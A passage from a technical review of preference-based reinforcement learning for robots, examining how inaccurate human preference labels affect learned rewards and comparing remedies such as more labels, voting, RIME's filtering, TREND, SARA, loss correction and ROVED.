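Dandekar and colleagues argue that even regret relies on too strong an assumption, because it scores each action as if the robot would behave perfectly afterwards. A person may instead consider what this particular robot can do. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a poor one, so two people with the same goal can label the pair differently because they disagree about how well the car will drive.

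The experiment had 259 participants, recruited online. Before labelling, one group watched a video of a simulated car driving safely, another saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove legally along the same route, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

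People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen safe driving. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small. Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, leaving ties aside. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence and dropped almost half of the participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

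Both groups did the same task with the same kinds of clip. If they disagreed on a pair, one group's answer would be wrong under a single ground-truth reward. A video that people watch beforehand can therefore make their labels more or less "accurate" without changing how carefully they work.

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the consequences on a grid of 49 squares, where a robot had to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. The robot took random actions on a fixed share of its steps, and a scripted labeller compared its paths while assuming some share of random actions, right or wrong:

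| Labeller's assumption | Robot never random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the highest return at three of the four levels, the exception being 10%, where the labeller who assumed perfect control did better. But when the robot was clumsy, training on that labeller's labels taught it to walk close to the cliff, where it often fell off. Judging by what an ideal robot would do is therefore a mistake if the real robot can't do it, although a reward-based test of label accuracy wouldn't show this.

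### The case against the labellers

These explanations can seem weak when the robot fails at its task, especially for standing, which leaves little room for taste. Policies trained on the crowd's labels stayed at a normalised return of about 0.6, while those trained on the scripted teacher's labels rose to 0.96. Over the ten rounds, the crowd's labels also matched the reward least often on standing, even though labellers agreed strongly with one another on most of its pairs by the eighth round.

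The crowd may have accepted a posture that doesn't earn the full reward. The full score requires a torso height of 1.2 metres. By the suite's formula, a Walker that crouches with a perfectly upright torso at 0.9 metres earns 67% of the maximum, which is close to what the crowd-trained policies achieved. Someone watching a clip can't measure the height and might call this standing. Other behaviours could produce a similar score, but if the policies did crouch, the labels were wrong for an engineer who needs a robot to stand at full height.

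The score is also open to dispute. Metcalf and colleagues evaluated every policy on the same reward that the crowd had disagreed with, so a policy that followed the crowd's judgement perfectly would still have lost points. PEBBLE's one-legged Walker shows that a policy can score perfectly and still be far from what people want. To find out which policies people think stand or walk better, the researchers would have had to show the finished policies to new people.

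The drone study gives no reward score for the policy trained on human labels, and the annotator chose which version of that policy to fly. The labels came from simulated flights, and the policy flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. That is a good result for labels that matched the ground-truth reward only 60.7% of the time, but the test was easy. All four policies flew the loops, including one trained with an older preference method that, in simulation, had reached only 55% of the return achieved by training directly on the reward. The flights therefore show that the human labels were good enough for this manoeuvre, but not that they were better than the reward.

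The annotator also taught the drone to fly a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward. Label accuracy as defined here can't be measured for such a task, because there is no ground-truth reward to compare the labels with.

Part of this problem goes away when the test of success depends on neither the reward's details nor the labeller's taste. In the window task, for example, the robot succeeds if the window is open. PEBBLE struggled to learn this task with 400 labels from the five volunteers. *Residual Reward Models* introduces a method that did better, but that method also had a simple hand-written reward for moving the hand towards the handle. PEBBLE usually gets thousands of labels on such tasks, so its failure is stronger evidence of too few labels than of poor judgement by the volunteers.

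Repeating some of the pairs would help to separate slips from settled disagreement. If a person slips independently with probability $e$ each time, they give the same answer twice with probability

$$(1-e)^2+e^2$$

If the drone annotator had repeated their answer on 82% of such pairs, the slip rate would be 10%. Their settled judgement would then have to differ from the reward on about 37% of pairs to produce the observed mismatch of 39%. Collecting more labels from this person would average out the slips, but the robot would also learn their settled judgement more precisely, whether or not it was right.

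## Can more labels, filtering or demonstrations make up for inaccurate labels?

More labels, filtering or demonstrations can often make up for inaccurate labels if the errors are mostly random and accuracy stays well above chance. At 70% accuracy, doubling the number of labels can restore much of the lost performance. With filtering and one to three demonstrations, a simulated arm learned three tasks from labels that were only 60% accurate. But each remedy needs something extra, such as more labels, a demonstration, some accurate labels or an estimate of the error rate. Researchers have also tested few of these remedies with people.

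### More labels

Cheng and colleagues gave RIME and PEBBLE twice as many labels at the same error rate. Each result is a mean of five runs, and the Button Press results are success rates.

| Task and labels | Error rate | RIME | RIME, doubled | PEBBLE | PEBBLE, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 to 1,000 | 20% | 806 | 894 | 490 | 656 |
| | 30% | 493 | 741 | 230 | 431 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 to 4,000 | 20% | 400 | 477 | 171 | 212 |
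| | 30% | 117 | 301 | 125 | 165 |
| Button Press, 10,000 to 20,000 | 20% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| | 30% | 38.8% | 80.0% | 17.8% | 22.0% |

At 30% error, the benefit of extra labels depended on the method. The extra labels raised RIME's return by half on the Walker and more than doubled its results on the other two tasks. PEBBLE also gained on the Walker, but its success rate on Button Press stayed near 20% even with 20,000 labels.

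RIME's results on the Walker roughly fit the squared rule from the theory between 20% and 30% error. By that rule, 500 labels at 20% error are equivalent to 180 clean ones, and 1,000 labels at 30% error are equivalent to 160. The return was 806 with the 500 labels and 741 with the 1,000.

At higher error rates, the rule is far too optimistic. Cheng and colleagues also gave RIME up to ten times as many labels:

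| Task | Error rate | 1,000 labels | 5,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 40% | 498 | 501 | 555 |
| Walker | 45% | 164 | 211 | 313 |
| Cheetah | 35% | 404 | 440 | 504 |
| Cheetah | 40% | 247 | 347 | 393 |

By the squared rule, 10,000 labels at 40% error are equivalent to 400 error-free labels. On the Walker, RIME did worse than the rule predicts, reaching only 555 with those 10,000 labels but 909 with 500 labels at 10% error, which are equivalent to only 320 error-free labels. On the Cheetah, the rule predicts that 2,250 labels at 40% error would match 1,000 at 35%, but even 10,000 did slightly worse.

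One possible reason is RIME's filter, which may learn from early wrong labels and then reject correct ones, as it probably did with structured errors on the Cheetah. Running PEBBLE with 10,000 labels at the same error rates would help show whether the filter is the cause.

Collecting many labels may make up for errors better when the errors fall on close pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes training models of several sizes on 300,000 comparisons, with errors drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. Although 33.6% of the labels were wrong, the results followed the same mathematical trend as with error-free labels, only slightly less closely. The paper's theory also predicts this trend for noisy labels, but only with more comparisons. The 300,000 comparisons are almost four times the largest budget Cheng and colleagues used for hammering.

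### Several votes on one pair

Researchers can also use extra labelling time to ask several people about the same pair. If each person is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the majority answer is right 78% of the time with three people and 84% with five.

Labelling new pairs usually provides more information, though. The table compares three ways of spending 900 judgements, again by the squared rule:

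| Use of 900 judgements | Label accuracy | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 900 pairs, one judgement each | 70% | 144 |
| 300 pairs, majority of three | 78% | 97 |
| 180 pairs, majority of five | 84% | 82 |

Part of the loss comes from treating a 2–1 vote the same as a 3–0 vote. Training on the individual answers instead of the majority vote avoids that part.

Voting is more worthwhile if the learning method's success rate falls sharply below a certain label accuracy. On Button Press, PEBBLE's success rate drops from 93% with 10% label error to 22% with 20%, and doubling the number of labels hardly helps. If three people are each 80% accurate and judge independently, their majority vote would be about 90% accurate. For this method and task, three judgements on each of 10,000 pairs should therefore work much better than one judgement on each of 20,000 pairs.

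Majority voting does not remove errors that people share. Suppose that on 20% of pairs, 70% of people choose the wrong clip, perhaps because a fault is hard to see, and on the other pairs, 80% choose the right one. Each person is right 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is right on only 76% of pairs, and adding more votes cannot raise this above 81%.

### How RIME filters labels

RIME looks for wrong labels by comparing each label with the reward model's prediction. It measures their disagreement by the label's loss, which is $-\ln p$ if the model gave the labelled choice a probability of $p$. The procedure has five steps:

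1. Before any labelling, the program trains the reward model to predict the exploration bonus that PEBBLE gives for novel states, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.
2. After each round of labelling, it computes the loss of every stored label.
3. It trains on labels whose loss is below a lower threshold.
4. If a label's loss is above 6.9, it flips the label and trains on the flipped version. This happens when the model gave the labelled choice a probability below 1 in 1,000.
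5. It leaves out the labels in between, which can return later if the model's predictions change.

The upper threshold is fixed, while the program recalculates the lower one during training:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}}=-\ln\rho+\alpha\rho+\beta_t\,s$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels used in the last update, $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The weight $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1, so the filter accepts more labels early on, when the model's predictions are least reliable.

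The first two terms come from a theorem about how far apart the losses of correct and flipped labels must be. If the reward model gives every correct label a probability of at least 80%, no correct label has a loss above 0.22 and every flipped one has a loss of at least 1.61. Any threshold between these values would separate them perfectly. But if the model gives a correct label a probability of only 50%, the flipped label has the same loss, 0.69, and no threshold can distinguish them. This often happens with close pairs, even when the reward model is good.

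RIME has no information about which labels are correct, so it takes $\rho$ from the labels it has already accepted, which makes the method partly circular. On the Walker, the lower threshold settled at 0.97, which excludes labels to which the model assigns a probability below 38%. On Button Press it settled at 0.71, a cutoff of 49%. At that cutoff the filter rejected almost every label that contradicted the model, which works well only if the model is mostly right.

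### What the filter contributes

Cheng and colleagues removed parts of RIME to see what each contributed. The results are again means of five runs, and the runs at 30% error used twice as many labels as those at 10%.

| Version | Walker, 10% error | Walker, 30% | Button Press, 10% | Button Press, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93.1% | 22.0% |
| Pre-trained reward model, no filter | 821 | 483 | 92.7% | 25.8% |
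| Filter, no pre-training | 688 | 457 | 97.2% | 64.7% |
| Pre-training, flipping only | 886 | 492 | 89.8% | 35.1% |
| Pre-training, leaving out only | 842 | 693 | 96.9% | 51.4% |
| Full RIME | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

On Walker with 30% of labels wrong, the filter alone raised PEBBLE's return by 26 and pre-training alone raised it by 52, but together they raised it by 310. Cheng and colleagues explain that a filter has little information to work with when labels are scarce, so it needs a good starting point. On Button Press, with 20,000 labels, the filter achieved most of the gain without pre-training. Leaving out suspect labels seems to matter more than flipping them, although the spread between runs on Button Press was about 30 percentage points.

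They also added four standard remedies for wrong labels to PEBBLE, all at 30% error:

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| Drop the labels with the largest losses | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36.0% | 20.2% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
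| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

The figure of 125 for PEBBLE on the Quadruped is probably too low to compare with RIME's 301. It matches PEBBLE's result with 2,000 labels, but RIME's figure comes from 4,000. With 4,000 labels, Cheng and colleagues report 165 for PEBBLE.

Mean absolute error and truncated cross-entropy limit the influence of any single label on training. Suppose the reward model scores one segment 5 higher than the other, but the label marks the other as preferred. The gradient with respect to that score difference has a magnitude of 0.99 under ordinary cross-entropy and about 0.01 under mean absolute error, so with mean absolute error, labels that strongly contradict the model have almost no effect. Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with 0.95 and a label of 0 with 0.05. It changes right and wrong labels by the same amount, which may be why it didn't help.

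Dropping the labels with the largest losses did nearly as well as RIME on the Quadruped and Button Press. This simple rule had an advantage, because its limit on the share of dropped labels was set to 30%, exactly the true error rate, which RIME doesn't use. But the rule also did better than RIME's filter without pre-training (572 against 457 on the Walker and 74% against 65% on Button Press), so RIME's lead over the simple rule may come more from pre-training than from its more elaborate thresholds.

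RIME is one of the few methods here that have been tested with people, in the backflip experiment with five students. However, Li and colleagues found that RIME often does worse than methods without a filter when label errors depend on the pair being compared.

### Three filters and a few demonstrations

A reward model that filters its own training data can become increasingly confident in its mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by training three reward models that select data for one another. In each batch of labels, the first model picks the 60% with the smallest losses and passes them to the second model for training. The second does the same for the third, and the third for the first. The models start from different random weights and train on the data in different orders, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

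TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations of the task. The policy first learns to imitate them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase. Demonstrations then make up half of the policy's training data, and a quarter after 50,000 steps. The policy therefore always has some error-free guidance that doesn't depend on the learned reward.

Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three Meta-World tasks with uniform label error rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, using five runs per condition. TREND did better than PEBBLE and RIME at every error rate, even when those methods had the same demonstrations. At 40% error, TREND succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on each task, with one demonstration for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer.

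On Button Press at 40% error, PEBBLE alone failed completely. With the three filters and no demonstration, the success rate was about 40%, and one demonstration raised it to about 90%. Adding the demonstration to PEBBLE without the filters avoided total failure but didn't produce a good policy. Imitating the demonstrations without any reward learning also did worse than TREND, so the labels were still useful.

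On Hammer, with 40% of labels wrong, about 80% of the labels that TREND's filters selected were correct. Of every 1,000 labels, TREND would therefore keep about 480 correct ones and 120 wrong ones, and discard 280 wrong ones and 120 correct ones. When each model selected its own data instead, the success rate was lower, though still higher than PEBBLE's.

TREND can be used without knowing the error rate, but a rough estimate helps. Huang and colleagues used a 60% selection rate throughout, which is also the share of correct labels when 40% are wrong. Rates between 50% and 65% worked on Hammer, though performance can suffer if the rate is too high or too low. TREND mainly requires somebody who can demonstrate the task, which is easier for opening a drawer than for a backflip.

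One TREND experiment used labels from a vision-language model, Gemini-1.5-Flash, whose errors were not artificial, though no people labelled clips for any of the experiments. On the drawer task, 36.4% of the model's labels were wrong. Training directly on the labels gave a success rate of about 20%, adding one demonstration raised it to about 40%, and TREND reached about 90%. On Hammer and Button Press, the model's error rate was as high as 50%, and TREND also performed poorly.

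A small set of expert demonstrations can replace the human labeller. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) presents a method that uses these demonstrations to judge how far each of the robot's own attempts has progressed, then compares the attempts by their progress. The labels then depend on how well this measure of progress reflects the task instead of on a person's accuracy.

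### Allowing for a share of wrong labels

Some methods tolerate errors without trying to work out which labels are wrong. The method of Xie and colleagues, which discards candidate reward functions after each batch of ten labels, does this with an allowance γ, the largest share of wrong labels that the engineer expects in a batch. Without it, a single wrong label could rule out the true reward for good. A candidate survives a batch of $N$ labels if the number it agrees with, $V$, satisfies

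$$V\ge\lfloor(1-\gamma)N\rfloor$$

With γ = 20%, a candidate must agree with at least eight of the ten labels in each batch. The true reward agrees with every correct label, so it is kept as long as no batch contains more than two errors.

Xie and colleagues compared this with PEBBLE's reward-learning method. The last column shows the score when the robot uses the true reward, and the other columns show means of five runs.

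| Task | Method | No errors | 10% | 20% | 30% | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | Batch cutting | 138 | 137 | 131 | 111 | 149 |
| | PEBBLE's reward learning | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 | |
| Walker | Batch cutting | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 | 473 |
| | PEBBLE's reward learning | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 | |
| Humanoid, stand up | Batch cutting | 135 | 148 | 118 | 107 | 210 |
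| | PEBBLE's reward learning | 107 | 86 | 84 | 69 | |

With 30% of labels wrong, batch cutting kept between 79% and 91% of the score it reached with error-free labels. PEBBLE's reward learning also did fairly well on the Walker, keeping 62%. One reason may be that these robots didn't train a policy. They simulated many possible actions and chose those with the highest learned reward, so they had no Q-network to accumulate errors.

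These tests favoured the method because the allowance always equalled the true error rate. In a separate test on the Walker with 20% error, an allowance of 30% worked about as well as one of 20%, but an allowance of zero greatly reduced performance. An engineer can therefore overestimate the error rate somewhat, although Xie and colleagues expect a larger allowance to require more labels.

The guarantee is also weaker for a real labeller. In the experiments, a program flipped a random selection of labels in each batch, apparently a fixed share. A person who errs independently on 20% of pairs will make more than two mistakes in about 32% of batches of ten. Over the 120 batches planned for the Walker, the true reward would almost certainly fail the test at some point. The method might still find a good approximation, but the experiments did not test it with human labellers.

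### Scoring behaviour by similarity

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* introduces SARA, which splits the labelled pairs into a set of preferred clips and a set of rejected ones. It ignores which clip was compared with which. A neural network learns to summarise each set as a list of numbers, so that summaries of preferred clips resemble one another and differ from those of rejected clips. The reward for new behaviour is its similarity to the summary of all preferred clips. A clip wrongly labelled as preferred has little influence if it looks unlike the others in the set.

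The researchers used existing preference labels for D4RL recordings, including labels from people, and randomly flipped some of them. Their "0%" therefore means no added errors, and the original labels may already contain some. The table gives average scores over the six datasets in their main comparison, with eight runs each:

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | 78 | 78 | 78 | 71 |
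| Preference Transformer (a Bradley–Terry reward model) | 77 | 77 | 67 | 61 |
| The same, dropping labels with large losses | 75 | 74 | 71 | 64 |
| DPPO (no reward model) | 70 | 68 | 55 | 52 |

SARA's score did not drop with up to 20% of labels flipped, and dropped about 9% with 40% flipped. But these scores probably understate how much wrong labels damage the reward, because policies trained offline can do well with a bad reward. On one Walker dataset with 40% of labels flipped, the Preference Transformer's reward had a correlation of −0.14 with the true reward, yet its policy scored 94, compared with 110 without flips.

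The correlations themselves are better evidence for SARA. On the same dataset, SARA's correlation with the true reward was 0.84 with no labels flipped, 0.81 with 20% flipped and 0.51 with 40% flipped. The Preference Transformer's correlations were 0.50, 0.11 and −0.14. SARA had the highest correlation on every dataset at every error rate.

SARA doesn't need to know the error rate, but it has so far learned only from fixed recordings. Its use of human labels is an advantage, though the errors added to them were still uniform. People with different tastes are another problem, because a single summary or reward function has to average their judgements. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, train several reward models and combine them with weights that depend on the clip. They report more reliable policies on locomotion and manipulation tasks than with a single reward model.

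### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

If errors are uniform and the error rate is known, the learner can cancel their average effect exactly. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this for language models, and note that the same correction applies to reward models. If $L(y)$ is the ordinary loss for the label $y$ and $L(1-y)$ is the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

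$$\hat L(y)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y)-\varepsilon\,L(1-y)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the reward model scores the better segment 5 higher than the other, and 30% of labels are wrong. The ordinary loss is 0.007 for a correct label and 5.007 for a flipped one. The corrected losses are −3.74 and 8.76. Weighted by how often each label occurs, they average $0.7\times(-3.74)+0.3\times 8.76$, which apart from rounding equals 0.007, the ordinary loss for a correct label.

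The price is a larger spread. For a predicted gap of Δ, the standard deviation of the corrected loss is

$$|\Delta|\,\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

| Error rate | Standard deviation for a gap of 5 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 3.3 |
| 30% | 5.7 |
| 40% | 12.2 |
| 45% | 24.9 |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that omitting the division by $1-2\varepsilon$ keeps the spread bounded without changing the best solution. But it also shrinks the useful signal by the same factor, so the learner still needs more labels as accuracy falls. The correction removes the distortion that flipped labels cause in the reward gaps, but it can't restore the information lost through those flips.

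The correction has another weakness when there are few labels. The corrected loss becomes ever more negative as the predicted gap grows in the direction of the label, so a neural network that can fit every label separately could keep lowering its loss by exaggerating the gaps, including those with the wrong sign. Limiting the size of the reward, as PEBBLE does, limits this exaggeration.

Label smoothing looks similar but has the opposite effect, because it adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it. When 30% of labels are wrong, the better segment wins 70% of comparisons and the fitted gap is 0.85. Smoothing the labels by another 30% lowers the fitted probability to 58% and the gap to 0.32.

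The correction performed better than the ordinary loss and smoothing on two text tasks with artificially flipped labels, but Ray Chowdhury and colleagues didn't test it on robots. In practice, they choose the error rate by cross-validation. People make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so a single error rate would correct too much on clear pairs, making those gaps too large, and too little on close ones.

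### Saving accurate labels for uncertain pairs

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents ROVED, a method that combines an accurate but expensive labeller with a cheap but unreliable one. The cheap labeller is a small model that scores how well an image matches a sentence such as "open the door". It adds up these scores over each segment and labels the segment with the higher total as preferred.

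ROVED then sorts the cheap labels using RIME's thresholds. It accepts those that agree with the reward model, flips those that contradict it very strongly, and treats the rest as uncertain. In each round of 128 pairs, it sends up to 32 uncertain ones to the accurate labeller, which Ghosh and colleagues call the oracle. The oracle's answers train the reward model and improve the cheap labeller.

On eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED generally matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle labels. It needed about 64% fewer on Button Press, 67% fewer on Sweep Into and 80% fewer on opening a drawer. Policies trained on the cheap labeller's scores alone had little success. Training the cheap labeller on one task, such as closing a window, also reduced the oracle labels needed for related tasks, such as opening one, by between 75% and 90%.

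The choice of pairs contributed to this result. With randomly chosen pairs, ROVED could still do better than PEBBLE with the same number of oracle labels, but it did worse than when it chose uncertain pairs. Improving the non-oracle labeller was also important, because without that step the success rate rose at first and then dropped.

ROVED reduces the number of accurate labels needed, but not how accurate they have to be. Ghosh and colleagues write that the oracle that supplies these labels can be a person, but their experiments used only automated labellers, including the large vision-language model Gemini-1.5-Pro. With Gemini as the oracle, ROVED did as well with 10,000 labels as an earlier method did with 20,000.

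A person's labels might be less accurate than these results suggest. The uncertain pairs that ROVED selects probably include many whose segments are nearly equal, and people judge such pairs least accurately. Someone who is right on 80% of random pairs could be right on far fewer of the selected ones. Before relying on such a method, an engineer should measure the person's accuracy on the selected pairs, for instance on a simulated task with a known reward.
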